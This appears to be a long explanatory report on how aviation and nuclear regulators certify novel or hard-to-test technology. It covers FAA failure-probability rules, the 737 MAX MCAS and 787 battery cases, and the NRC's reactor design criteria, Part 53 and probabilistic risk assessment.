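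Now suppose that 1 percent of channel failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a fluid leak that soaks both computers. The function then fails once in 10 million hours, 100 times more often than the limit allows. A third channel would hardly help, because the same leak would soak it too. To meet the limit, the designer has to keep shared causes to about one channel failure in 10,000. Service records are unlikely to confirm this, since channels this reliable would take a billion operating hours to produce 10,000 failures.

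The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent, so the same ban covers them. Applicants examine each area of the airplane for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. They also study events, such as bird strikes and burst tires, that could disable several systems at once, and look for design, manufacturing and maintenance errors common to both channels. The FAA's list of possible shared causes includes a sensor that supplies data to more than one system.

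Separate wiring and power supplies can make physical faults nearly independent, but they do not protect against a mistake in software that both channels run. Some designers therefore have different teams write separate versions. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes the best-known test of this idea, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because people find the same parts of a problem hard.

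### Why testing cannot confirm the figure

A company might hope to avoid these assumptions by running the finished system until it had enough evidence. If a system fails at a constant rate of *p* per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*pt*). To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no worse than *p*, the system must run without failing for so long that a system with rate *p* would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−*pt*) = 0.05 gives *t* ≈ 3/*p*.

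For a rate of one in a billion, that means 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten copies running together would need 34,000 years. A single failure would lengthen the test, and any significant change to the software would cast doubt on the hours already logged.

Butler and Finelli of NASA also considered whether engineers could estimate a program's reliability by extrapolating from the rate at which they find and fix bugs. They fitted a trend to data from six experimental programs and calculated how long testers would need to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Even then, the estimate would depend on a trend that nobody had checked at such low failure rates.

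Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest". But the difficulty depends on what the software does. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, testers could reach the same standard in 16 days for a program that handled one input a month, if they could check each answer in a tenth of a second. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require measurement, and a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

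### Process standards for software

Regulators instead look at how the company developed the software. The FAA calls this development assurance and accepts it for systems too complex to test exhaustively. The main software standard is DO-178, from the industry body RTCA. It assigns software to one of five levels, from A, where an error could be catastrophic, to E, where an error would not affect safety. The current version has 71 objectives for level A, 26 for level D and none for level E.

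Developers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test that checks it. For level A, someone other than the author must do much of the checking, and tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program deploys the spoilers only when the wheels are turning and the throttle is at idle, the tests must show that changing either condition alone stops the deployment.

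A company can show that it met all 71 objectives, but nobody can use that to calculate how often the software will fail. Butler and Finelli thought that using computers in more life-critical systems would cause more and more disasters unless engineers changed how they designed and checked software. Since they wrote, airline accident rates have fallen a long way, while software has taken over much more of the work of flying. That record is evidence that the process works, although better engines, training and collision warnings also contributed.

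The larger gap is that DO-178 is mainly a way to make sure software does what its requirements specify. If the requirements are dangerous, software developed by following the process perfectly will reliably do something dangerous. The system safety assessment under section 25.1309 is supposed to catch dangerous requirements earlier.

### What changed in August 2024

The FAA revised section 25.1309 on August 27, 2024, the first major change to its safety criteria since 1970. The main reason was latent failures, which are faults that nobody notices when they occur. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), which proposed the revision, cites a Lauda Air Boeing 767 that crashed in 1991, killing 223 people. The airplane had taken off with undetected contamination in a valve in its thrust reverser, the device that redirects engine thrust to slow an airplane on landing. A short circuit then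 caused the reverser to deploy in flight.

An average can hide this kind of risk. Suppose a valve has an undetected fault 1 percent of the time, and the second failure needed for a crash occurs once in 10 million hours. On average, the two together cause one crash in a billion hours, which meets the guideline. But one flight in 100 departs with the valve already faulty, and on that flight a single further failure would cause a crash.

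The new rule adds three requirements for catastrophes that need only two failures, one of them hidden. The company must show that adding more protection is impractical. The probability that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, a failure that would complete the catastrophe must be remote, which means no more than about once in 100,000 hours. The one-in-a-billion limit still applies, so if the probability of the hidden failure is 1 in 1,000, the second failure must occur no more than once in a million hours.

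The FAA had proposed applying the limit of one in 1,000 to a much wider set of hidden faults. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would include faults that are dangerous only in combination with three or four others. The FAA agreed and moved the wider limit into guidance. Companies must still eliminate these faults where practical, and otherwise shorten the time they can go unnoticed. Any inspection that the safety assessment depends on is now a mandatory part of the airplane's maintenance instructions.

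The 2024 revision also restored the general ban on catastrophic single failures, which the FAA had introduced in 1965 and accidentally deleted from section 25.1309 in 1970. In the meantime, the FAA had kept the principle in guidance and in the rules for some systems. The revision made "hazardous" a separate category, where the old rule had used one broad category for everything between minor and catastrophic.

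Another change, the new section 25.302, requires companies to account for system failures that can increase the loads on an airplane's structure. Some airplanes use software to limit the loads on their wings or tail, and if that software fails, the structure can face more force than its designers planned for. The section keeps the factor of 1.5 for frequent failures and allows smaller margins for rarer ones.

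Little of this was new to manufacturers. An advisory group had finished its recommendations in 2010, and European regulators adopted them in 2020. The FAA had applied most of the criteria to individual airplanes for about 15 years, through special conditions and findings of equivalent safety. Writing the criteria into Part 25 gave applicants a single set of requirements, so they no longer had to negotiate the same points on each project.

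The revision tightened some rules but relaxed the one for thrust reversers. A manufacturer may now show either that the airplane stays controllable if a reverser deploys in flight or that such a deployment is extremely improbable. One commenter objected to the second option and cited three recent incidents, but the FAA answered that none of them had been an actual deployment. After comments closed, a reverser on a FedEx MD-11 deployed in flight. The FAA pointed out that the manufacturer had relied on controllability at some speeds and altitudes and on reliability at the rest.

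### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017 as a new version of an airplane it had first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up when the airplane was already flying at a steep angle to the air. To meet Part 25's handling requirements, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

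The first version of MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed maneuvers and needed signals from two different kinds of sensor. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds. The new version could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and could do so repeatedly. It relied on only one of the airplane's two sensors for the angle of the airflow.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which allowed it to occur as often as once in 100,000 hours. Under a "catastrophic" rating, the ban on catastrophic single failures would have applied and ruled out the single sensor.

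The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that a crew would recognize the problem within seconds, counteract it with the controls and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moved the tail. Boeing's engineers tested this in a simulator by moving the tail unexpectedly. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that they had not simulated a faulty sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings. Congressional investigators later reported that in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

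On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times before the airplane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. The Ethiopian crew had switched off the motor, as the procedure directed, but could not move the tail by hand at high speed and turned the motor back on.

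Boeing's assumption that crews would respond correctly had some basis. A different crew had flown the Lion Air airplane the day before with the same fault, switched off the motor and landed safely, with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit. But the safety assessment held only if nearly every crew succeeded. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed the software.

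Investigators found no coding error that caused the crashes. The software followed its requirements, so the DO-178 checks did not reveal the problem. The section on catastrophic failures would have ruled out the design, but only if someone had rated the failure correctly. The FAA was unlikely to notice the mistake because it had delegated much of the review to Boeing. In 2019, an international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about the expansion of MCAS. The manual for pilots did not explain the system.

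The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. The revised software compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate if they differ by much. It acts only once each time the airflow angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

In 2020 Congress required that safety assessments of significant design changes use realistic pilot response times. According to the FAA, section 25.1309 already required companies to assess every change that affects a system and to consider what the crew would have to do. Under the FAA's more specific 2024 guidance, companies should check that crews will recognize a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time, and should consider what happens if they don't. Complicated cases may need a simulator or flight test. The FAA does not think anyone can yet calculate the probability of a crew error. If specialists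 judge that a warning is recognizable and the workload is reasonable, the company may still assume the pilots will respond correctly.

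## The Boeing 787 battery, a part that no rule covered

Part 25 covered the flight software on the 737 MAX but had no adequate rule for the batteries on the Boeing 787. Boeing applied for the 787's type certificate in March 2003 and told the FAA the next year that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries, which store more energy for their weight than older types. At the time, the FAA had not certified any large airplane with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries.

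### When a design does not fit the rules

Under Section 21.16 of the FAA's regulations (eCFR), the FAA writes special conditions for a design when the existing standards are inadequate because of a "novel or unusual design feature". These conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations, and the manufacturer has to meet them along with the rest of Part 25.

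A finding of equivalent safety applies when a rule covers a feature but the feature does not literally comply with it. The manufacturer must show that something else about the design makes up for the difference. The FAA's *Q3 2025 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2025) gives the example of exit signs that use a symbol where the rule calls for text.

An exemption releases the applicant from a rule. The FAA's *Petition For Exemption Guide* tells applicants to show that the rule burdens them, that they can provide at least the same level of safety without it, and that an exemption is in the public interest. For example, the FAA has exempted some airplanes from a ban on doors between passenger compartments, but only privately operated ones.

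Special conditions apply to a single certification program. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) forbids staff to use them to raise standards for familiar technology. They are still common. The 787 needed them on 13 subjects besides its batteries. The FAA numbers its special conditions for large airplanes, and the count rose from 359 in September 2007 to 887 in March 2026, an average of about 28 a year.

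### Nine requirements for a new battery

The FAA had extended its battery rules once before. The original Part 25 battery rules, from 1965, reworded older requirements. Manufacturers then began using nickel-cadmium batteries. After some of these caught fire, the FAA added rules for them in 1977 and 1978.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) for the 787 explained why these rules did not fit lithium-ion batteries. Overcharging can deposit metallic lithium inside a cell, and the lithium can ignite. The cells are also more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which heat sets off reactions that release more heat. Some contain a flammable liquid electrolyte. The FAA had never applied its fire rules for flammable fluids to the batteries of large airplanes, because the older types contained no flammable liquid that could leak.

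The FAA proposed nine requirements in April 2007. Four of them dealt most directly with overheating:

- The battery's design must preclude "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".
- Cells must stay at safe temperatures and pressures in any foreseeable charging or discharging, and during any failure of the charger or monitoring system not shown to be extremely remote.
- Explosive or toxic gases must not accumulate in hazardous quantities, with a similar exception for extremely remote failures.
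- The installation must protect the structure and essential systems from the most heat the battery could produce in a short circuit.

The other five covered flammable fluids, corrosive leaks, charging control, a low-charge warning, and maintenance. Most of the nine required a result and left the design to Boeing, although the one on charging required an automatic control system and a way to disconnect the battery. None specified a test for showing compliance.

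Only the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, commented. It wanted the FAA to require a way for the crew to put out a battery fire. The FAA replied that its requirements were intended to prevent such fires, and in September it adopted all nine unchanged.

### How Boeing showed compliance

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reconstructed the certification work in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). Boeing had hired the French company Thales to design part of the electrical system, and Thales had hired GS Yuasa of Kyoto to make the batteries. Each 787 carries two batteries of the same model. One powers essential equipment, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Each battery has eight cells and weighs about 62 pounds.

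In its safety assessment, Boeing classified a battery fire as catastrophic and the release of smoke without fire as hazardous. It concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and it added protections to make overcharging extremely improbable. It assumed that a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells would make that cell release smoke but would not start a fire or affect the other cells.

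The main evidence for this assumption was one test. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell in a preproduction battery to create a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke and the cells next to it warmed up, but none of them failed.

That same month, a development battery caught fire while charging at Securaplane, the company that made the charger. Investigators suspected that one cell short-circuited internally and that at least one other was then overcharged. In July 2009 a cell failed at another test facility, probably also because of an internal short circuit. The manufacturers redesigned the battery after each event, and the FAA knew about both. But the redesigns mainly added protection against improper charging, and the assumption about short circuits remained.

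Boeing also had to estimate how often a cell would vent, or burst its safety seal and release gas. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had failed. Boeing used these data to predict about one venting event in 10 million flight hours, which was at the limit for a hazardous failure.

The number of cells may well have been sufficient. By the formula for failure-free testing, *t* ≈ 3/*p*, confirming that rate for a battery takes 30 million battery hours, which 14,000 cells in groups of eight would accumulate in about two years of continuous use. The weakness was that these cells had been used in industrial equipment and never on an airplane, where changes in altitude, for example, put stress on cells that they never experience in industrial use. The NTSB considered GS Yuasa's statistical method normal for the industry but found no documented comparison of the two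 uses.

The FAA certified the 787 in August 2011.

### Two failures in nine days

On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, after the passengers and crew had left. A mechanic found two three-inch flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit and could not put them out with an extinguisher. Firefighters took about 80 minutes to remove the battery, and one received a minor burn. The airplane was less than three weeks old and had flown 169 hours.

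On January 16 the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 flying from Yamaguchi to Tokyo, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. Both Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s. Later that day the FAA ordered American operators to fix the battery system before flying again, and other countries also grounded the airplane.

The worldwide fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours, and cells had vented in both incidents. If Boeing's prediction had been right, the expected number of such events was

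52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052.

For independent events at a constant rate, the chance of two or more is

1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135,

or about 1 in 74,000. If the prediction applied to each battery separately, the two batteries on each airplane would double the expected number, and the chance would be about 1 in 19,000.

The observed rate was one event per 26,000 hours, almost 400 times the predicted rate. Two events are too few to give a precise rate, but even the low end of a 95 percent confidence interval is more than 40 times the predicted rate. A shared cause, such as a bad production batch or cold weather, could explain why the failures came so close together. The prediction would still have been wrong, because it was supposed to cover the batteries Boeing installed and the weather they flew in.

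### What the investigators found

The NTSB concluded that a short circuit inside one cell started the Boston fire and that thermal runaway spread to the rest of the battery. It did not establish what caused the short circuit. At GS Yuasa's factory, investigators found that manufacturing could leave metal debris and wrinkles inside cells, and that the final inspection could not reliably detect them.

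GS Yuasa had run its nail test at about the temperature of a typical flight, with the battery's metal case electrically isolated. On the airplane, wiring connects the case to the structure. Investigators repeated the test under different conditions:

| Who ran the test | Battery case | Temperature | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | Isolated | Typical of flight, 50–59°F | No |
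| NTSB and its testing contractor | Grounded | 52–57°F | No |
| NTSB and its testing contractor | Isolated | 158°F | Yes, to all cells |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Isolated | 86°F | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Grounded | 86°F | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Grounded | 158°F | Yes |

Boeing had approved the battery for use at up to 158°F, so the original test left out conditions that the design was supposed to withstand. Boeing had used the same limit for nickel-cadmium batteries on other airplanes. In NTSB tests, the 787's cells began to heat themselves at 144°F.

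The special conditions adequately prohibited uncontrolled increases in temperature. The failure was in how Boeing showed compliance with them. Its battery specification did not include a requirement for how the battery had to perform if one cell went into thermal runaway, so no certification test put a cell into that state. The safety assessment also assumed that a failure would stay in one cell, without stating or justifying that assumption. Draft FAA guidance that Boeing said it had followed called for assumptions to be stated and justified, and for extra caution in the analysis or design where the evidence was weak.

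Boeing reviewers acting for the FAA missed the problem, and so did FAA engineers. The NTSB thought they might have noticed it if the paperwork had linked each special condition to the assumptions and tests meant to satisfy it. The FAA had also never audited GS Yuasa. It considered the battery a backup system and therefore not critical, so its method for choosing which suppliers to inspect did not select the company. The NTSB recommended that the FAA bring in independent experts early when it certifies new technology.

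### A steel enclosure

Boeing changed the battery at three levels. It insulated the cells better, reduced the electrical stress on them and tightened manufacturing checks to make a cell less likely to fail. It put more insulation between cells to keep a failure from spreading. It also sealed the whole battery in a stainless steel enclosure with a titanium duct to the outside. If the cells released gas, a thin metal disc would burst and let the gas escape from the airplane.

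The FAA approved the changes on April 19, 2013, and its order requiring them took effect a week later, 100 days after the grounding. The special conditions had not required an enclosure that could handle the failure of every cell.

In January 2014 a technician at Narita airport saw white smoke coming from beneath a parked Japan Airlines 787, according to the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014). One cell in the main battery had failed despite the improvements. The failure did not spread to the other cells, and the duct carried the smoke outside.

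Boeing could make the airplane safe without knowing what caused the short circuits, because the damage a battery could do was limited. Each battery stores about 2.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity and holds a fixed amount of flammable liquid. Engineers could estimate the worst fire, build an enclosure to contain it, and test the enclosure by making cells fail on purpose.

It also helped that the battery was a single component that mechanics could replace. Part 25 already covered the wings, engines and most other systems, so the FAA did not have to decide again how safe each should be. It did review the rest of the airplane with Boeing, and in 2014 the joint team found that the 787 "was soundly designed".

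The FAA could also use the older batteries as a benchmark, asking whether a lithium-ion battery was as safe as the nickel-cadmium battery it replaced. Section 21.16 relies on this kind of comparison, which a regulator could not make for a frontier AI model because no earlier model has been certified.

### Still a special condition

The industry had begun work on a general standard before the fires. In 2006 the FAA chartered a committee at RTCA, which produced the DO-178 software standard, and Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa joined it. The committee published its battery standard, DO-311, in 2008, and the FAA accepted it as a means of compliance. After the 787 failures, the FAA worked with the committee on a revision, DO-311A, which came out in 2017 and includes a test of whether a battery can contain thermal runaway. The NTSB had worried that a standard for the battery alone might not account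 for how a manufacturer installs it, which had affected the results of the nail tests.

The FAA also tightened its usual wording for special conditions. The later version, in the FAA's *14 CFR, Part 25 Special conditions* (2022), omits the exception that the 787's conditions made for gases from extremely remote failures.

The 2007 conditions covered only lithium-ion batteries. In July 2013 a different type, a non-rechargeable lithium battery in an emergency beacon, started a fire on an empty 787 at London Heathrow. The FAA has since written separate requirements for such batteries, including its *Special Conditions* (2017) for a later version of the 787.

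The FAA wrote its special conditions on system failures and structural loads into Part 25 in 2024, but it still has not done the same with these requirements. Almost any rechargeable lithium battery on a large airplane needs special conditions, according to the FAA list from September 2025. The main exception is for very small batteries that the airplane does not need for safe operation.

Applicants have a good idea of what the FAA will require, because they can ask for the same conditions that applied to earlier airplanes, and draft FAA guidance gives an accepted way to meet them. Even so, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), published in March for emergency lighting batteries on three Textron business jet models, describes rechargeable lithium batteries as a "novel or unusual design feature".

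## Reactors that do not fit the water-cooled criteria

A reactor cooled by liquid sodium, molten salt or helium instead of water differs from existing plants in almost every part, whereas the FAA could treat the 787's battery as one unfamiliar part in a familiar airplane. Sodium and salt stay liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, so a broken pipe does not fill the building with steam. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, hazards that water-cooled plants do not have.

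For these reactors the General Design Criteria (GDC) are only guidance, so an applicant proposes its own principal design criteria and has to convince the NRC that a plant meeting them would be safe. It also has to justify leaving out anything the GDC cover. The applicant therefore drafts part of the standard as well as the design, and the NRC has to judge both.

In 2002 Sorensen's NRC paper concluded that slightly more than half of the GDC could apply to reactors without water coolant, and that the rest needed changes or replacements. This was one expert's judgment, not an agency finding. The NRC staff later reviewed each criterion in *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Non-Light-Water Reactors* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.232. The guide's general version for advanced reactors kept the original wording of only 15 of the 55 criteria. Its version for a type of helium-cooled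 reactor kept the wording of 11 and listed 16 as not applicable. These counts understate how useful the GDC are, because many of the changes only remove references to water-reactor equipment.

### Regulatory Guide 1.232

The guide took almost five years. The Department of Energy reviewed six types of reactor and proposed criteria in 2014. The NRC staff then wrote its own version and received more than 470 comments on two drafts. It published a general set of criteria and separate sets for sodium-cooled and helium-cooled reactors, because those two designs were mature enough, and different enough from each other, to need their own.

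An applicant may pick criteria from all three sets or write new ones. The guide's example is a reactor with fuel dissolved in molten salt, which may need new criteria for the liquid fuel. The criteria are not legal requirements, although they use words such as "shall" and "must" so that applicants can copy them.

The sodium set adds ten criteria that are not in the GDC. One requires heating systems, because sodium freezes well above room temperature and could block a pipe. Another requires two barriers between the reactor's sodium and any fluid that reacts with it.

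Criterion 16, on containment, shows how far an adapted criterion can move from the original:

| | Water-cooled plants | Helium-cooled plants |
|---|---|---|
| What the plant must have | A reactor containment and associated systems | A "functional containment" of several barriers, inside or outside the reactor and its cooling system |
| What it must do | Provide an "essentially leak-tight barrier" against uncontrolled releases | Control the release of radioactivity |
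| How long its design limits must hold | As long as accident conditions require | As long as accident conditions require |

The NRC's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria Background* explains that the building at a large water-cooled plant has to withstand the steam from a broken pipe and hold in whatever the fuel releases. The helium-cooled design instead relies mainly on its fuel, which is made of uranium particles smaller than a poppy seed, coated in layers of carbon and ceramic. The coatings are supposed to hold in the radioactive material even if all the helium escapes.

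This change makes 14 other criteria irrelevant, including those on containment leak tests and isolation valves. Two new criteria cover the reactor building. But the NRC now needs a different kind of evidence. Engineers can measure a containment building's leakage by pumping air into it, but they can't test every coating in a core with billions of particles, so they rely on samples and on control of the manufacturing process. The NRC staff wanted proof of the particles' performance "with a high degree of certainty". Better fuel also would not shield the reactor from hazards such as floods and aircraft, as a conventional containment does.

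### Oklo's application

In March 2020 the California company Oklo applied to build and operate the Aurora, a very small reactor, at Idaho National Laboratory. According to the NRC's *Aurora* project page, the design built on an earlier government test reactor, the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II (EBR-II), and on reactors for spacecraft.

The NRC staff found too many gaps to schedule a full review. Instead of rejecting the application, it tried a new two-step process. For the first five months, it would settle four basic questions:

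- What was the worst credible accident?
- Which equipment was "safety-related", meaning that the safety analysis depended on it?
- How much of the plant would the quality assurance program cover?
- Which regulations applied?

Only the last was settled by November 2020. Oklo had used its own method to find the worst credible accident, and said the Aurora needed no safety-related equipment to control the chain reaction, remove heat or hold in radioactive material. That might be true for a reactor this small, but the staff said Oklo never gave enough technical detail to show how it had reached these conclusions.

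In December 2020 Oklo asked for a pause, and the following July it submitted two reports on its methods. The NRC staff found the reports conceptual, without a procedure that someone else could repeat, and considered the revised versions no better. The NRC denied the application on January 6, 2022. Its denial letter, *Oklo Inc* (2022), cites Oklo's failure to supply information and makes no finding about whether the design was safe. Oklo was free to apply again.

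The letter also criticizes Oklo's preparation. In 2020, the NRC endorsed an industry method for choosing which accidents to analyze and for classifying equipment. Oklo had tried out this method but then used a different one. An applicant who departs from an accepted method has to get the new one approved before the NRC will accept its results.

### Kairos Power's application

Kairos Power, another California company, wanted to build a 35-megawatt test reactor called Hermes in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Hermes uses coated fuel particles like those in the helium-cooled design, packed into pebbles, and cools them with molten fluoride salt, a combination nobody had built before.

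Kairos split its case into single-subject reports and submitted many of them before its application. The NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2023) lists eleven reports, including ones on the coolant, the fuel, metals, graphite and the principal design criteria. Kairos adapted the criteria from Regulatory Guide 1.232, and its containment criterion follows the guide's version for helium-cooled reactors. The NRC approved the criteria in 2020, more than a year before Kairos applied for a construction permit in September 2021, so the staff could check the preliminary design against them when the application arrived.

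Kairos also used a simpler accident analysis than Oklo. Kairos assumed a release worse than it expected from any real accident and calculated the dose to people nearby. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that the doses were far below the limits. The committee wanted a further study of flammable gas from the reactor's graphite, but agreed that it could wait until the operating license. The NRC issued the construction permit on December 14, 2023.

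Kairos had an easier task in some ways. Hermes is a test reactor that will not sell electricity, and a construction permit requires only a preliminary design. Oklo had applied for a single license to build and operate, which requires a complete design. The staff made no final safety finding on any of Hermes's design features and kept a list of questions for later. Still, Oklo's review did not get past questions that an applicant for a construction permit also has to answer, such as how it chose which accidents to analyze.

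### Later permits

Other reactors without water coolant have also received construction permits:

| Reactor | Coolant | Application | Permit | Time from application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Molten salt | September 2021 | December 2023 | 26 months |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | Molten salt | August 2022 | September 2024 | 25 months |
| Hermes 2 | Molten salt | July 2023 | November 2024 | 16 months |
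| TerraPower's Kemmerer 1 | Sodium | March 2024 | March 2026 | 24 months |

Hermes 2 consists of two reactors much like the first Hermes, so the NRC staff could reuse earlier work. The staff finished the technical review in 12 months, four months ahead of schedule, according to *NRC Issues Safety Evaluation Supporting the Construction Permit Application*, a notice from GAIN, an Energy Department program for nuclear developers.

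Kemmerer 1, in Wyoming, is the only commercial power plant of the four. According to the NRC (2026), it was the first commercial reactor of any kind to get NRC construction approval in nearly a decade. POWER Magazine reported that the technical review took less than 18 months, nine months less than first estimated. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*, the whole process finished five months early but missed a later, more ambitious target.

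TerraPower also relies on a functional containment. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the plant would have no conventional containment structure to hold in radioactive material if the other barriers failed. TerraPower answers that sodium at low pressure cannot burst out as steam does. The company still has to defend its final design when it applies for an operating license.

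### Part 53

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would work for any reactor technology. The resulting rules, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. They leave out the GDC, such as Criterion 35, which requires water-cooled plants to have emergency cooling. Instead, the applicant determines which functions its reactor needs to contain radioactive material, and then which equipment will perform them.

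The eCFR rule *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) sets one firm limit for accidents, a radiation dose of 25 rem. It applies to design-basis accidents, which the safety-related equipment must be able to handle. A person at the edge of the site may not receive more than this dose in any two hours, and a person at the outer edge of the thinly populated zone around the plant may not receive more than this dose in the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The analysis must be pessimistic and assume that only the safety-related equipment works.

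For all other accidents, the applicant must measure the plant's overall risk and meet a target "acceptable to" the NRC. The rule does not give the target.

The plant must also have defense in depth. The safety analysis for these other accidents must not depend entirely on one piece of equipment, one human action or one procedure, "no matter how robust". This is looser than the single-failure criterion in the GDC. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that an applicant might not have to design for every possible single failure if it can rely on something else, such as a core that naturally slows its own chain reaction.

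Finally, the applicant must set performance criteria for each safety feature and show that the feature meets them. Acceptable evidence includes analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience. In a separate 2026 rule, the NRC also allowed applicants to rely on an Energy Department or War Department authorization of the same design. The applicant must then explain how the commercial plant differs from the one the department authorized.

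Part 53 is optional because Congress asked for that. Keeping it optional also protects companies that had already begun under the older rules. In March 2025, nearly all new applicants talking to the NRC were focused on those older rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that supports advanced reactors. TerraPower was one of these applicants.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

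Most applicants will use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to find the accidents and estimate the overall risk. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a pump failure or an earthquake. For each event, they trace what happens if each safety system works or fails, and estimate the probability of every branch. They also calculate how much radioactive material each branch would release and what dose people would receive. The failure probabilities often come from fault trees like those used in aircraft certification.

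Under the eCFR's *Analysis requirements* (2026), the applicant may instead use "other systematic risk evaluations" or combine them with a PRA. The rule does not define that phrase. A company with a very small reactor might argue that a bounding accident like the one Kairos used is enough. Whatever the method, the plant's owner must update the evaluation at least every five years.

Under the NRC's 1986 safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to each of two risks its neighbors already face: dying in an accident and dying of cancer. Americans' yearly risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, so the limit for sudden death from a reactor accident is 5 in 10 million per year. Their yearly risk of dying of cancer was about 2 in 1,000, so the limit for cancer deaths is 2 in a million per year.

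For water-cooled plants, the NRC usually checks simpler substitutes for the actual harm, such as whether the core would suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years. That test makes little sense for a reactor whose fuel is liquid in normal operation, so designs that are not water-cooled need a measure closer to the harm itself.

The industry method that Oklo tried and abandoned uses a frequency-consequence curve. The curve gives a target dose at the site boundary, over 30 days, for an accident sequence of a given frequency:

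| Frequency per plant per year | Target dose |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 rem |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 rem |
| 1 in 2 million | 750 rem |

Between these points, the target follows a straight line on a logarithmic graph. A dose of 750 rem would kill most people, so the curve allows a deadly accident if it is rare enough. The method uses the curve as a reference rather than a strict limit. It checks the safety goals separately by adding up all the sequences.

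Suppose a salt-cooled reactor loses its normal cooling once in ten years. The backup cooling fails one time in 1,000, and when it does, there is a 1 in 10 chance that enough fuel coatings break to release radioactive material. The frequency of the whole sequence is

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years.

If the dose at the boundary is 20 rem, the sequence is well below the curve, which allows about 110 rem at that frequency. The NRC estimates that 10 rem raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by 0.4 percentage points, so 20 rem would raise it by 0.8. The yearly risk of dying of cancer for someone at the boundary is then 0.00001 × 0.008, or 8 in 100 million, which is 4 percent of the safety goal.

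Now suppose the backup cooling really fails one time in 10. The sequence then happens once in 1,000 years, and the curve allows only 5 rem, so the same accident's 20-rem dose is four times the target. The plant's cancer risk at the boundary is also four times the goal. To support the original estimate with tests alone, engineers would need about 3,000 successful starts in a row.

### The dispute over Part 53

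Supporters of Part 53 think that applying rules written for one technology to another wastes time. The NRC (2026) says applicants will no longer need exemptions from requirements based on water-cooled reactors. An NRC official expected approvals within 18 months and application costs at least 50 percent lower, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). An earlier NRC analysis estimated that a single applicant would save $53.6 million to $68.2 million.

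These were forecasts, and the reviews under the older rules give some reason to doubt that those rules caused the delays. TerraPower's technical review also took less than 18 months. Hermes needed no exemptions, although many power plant rules do not apply to a test reactor.

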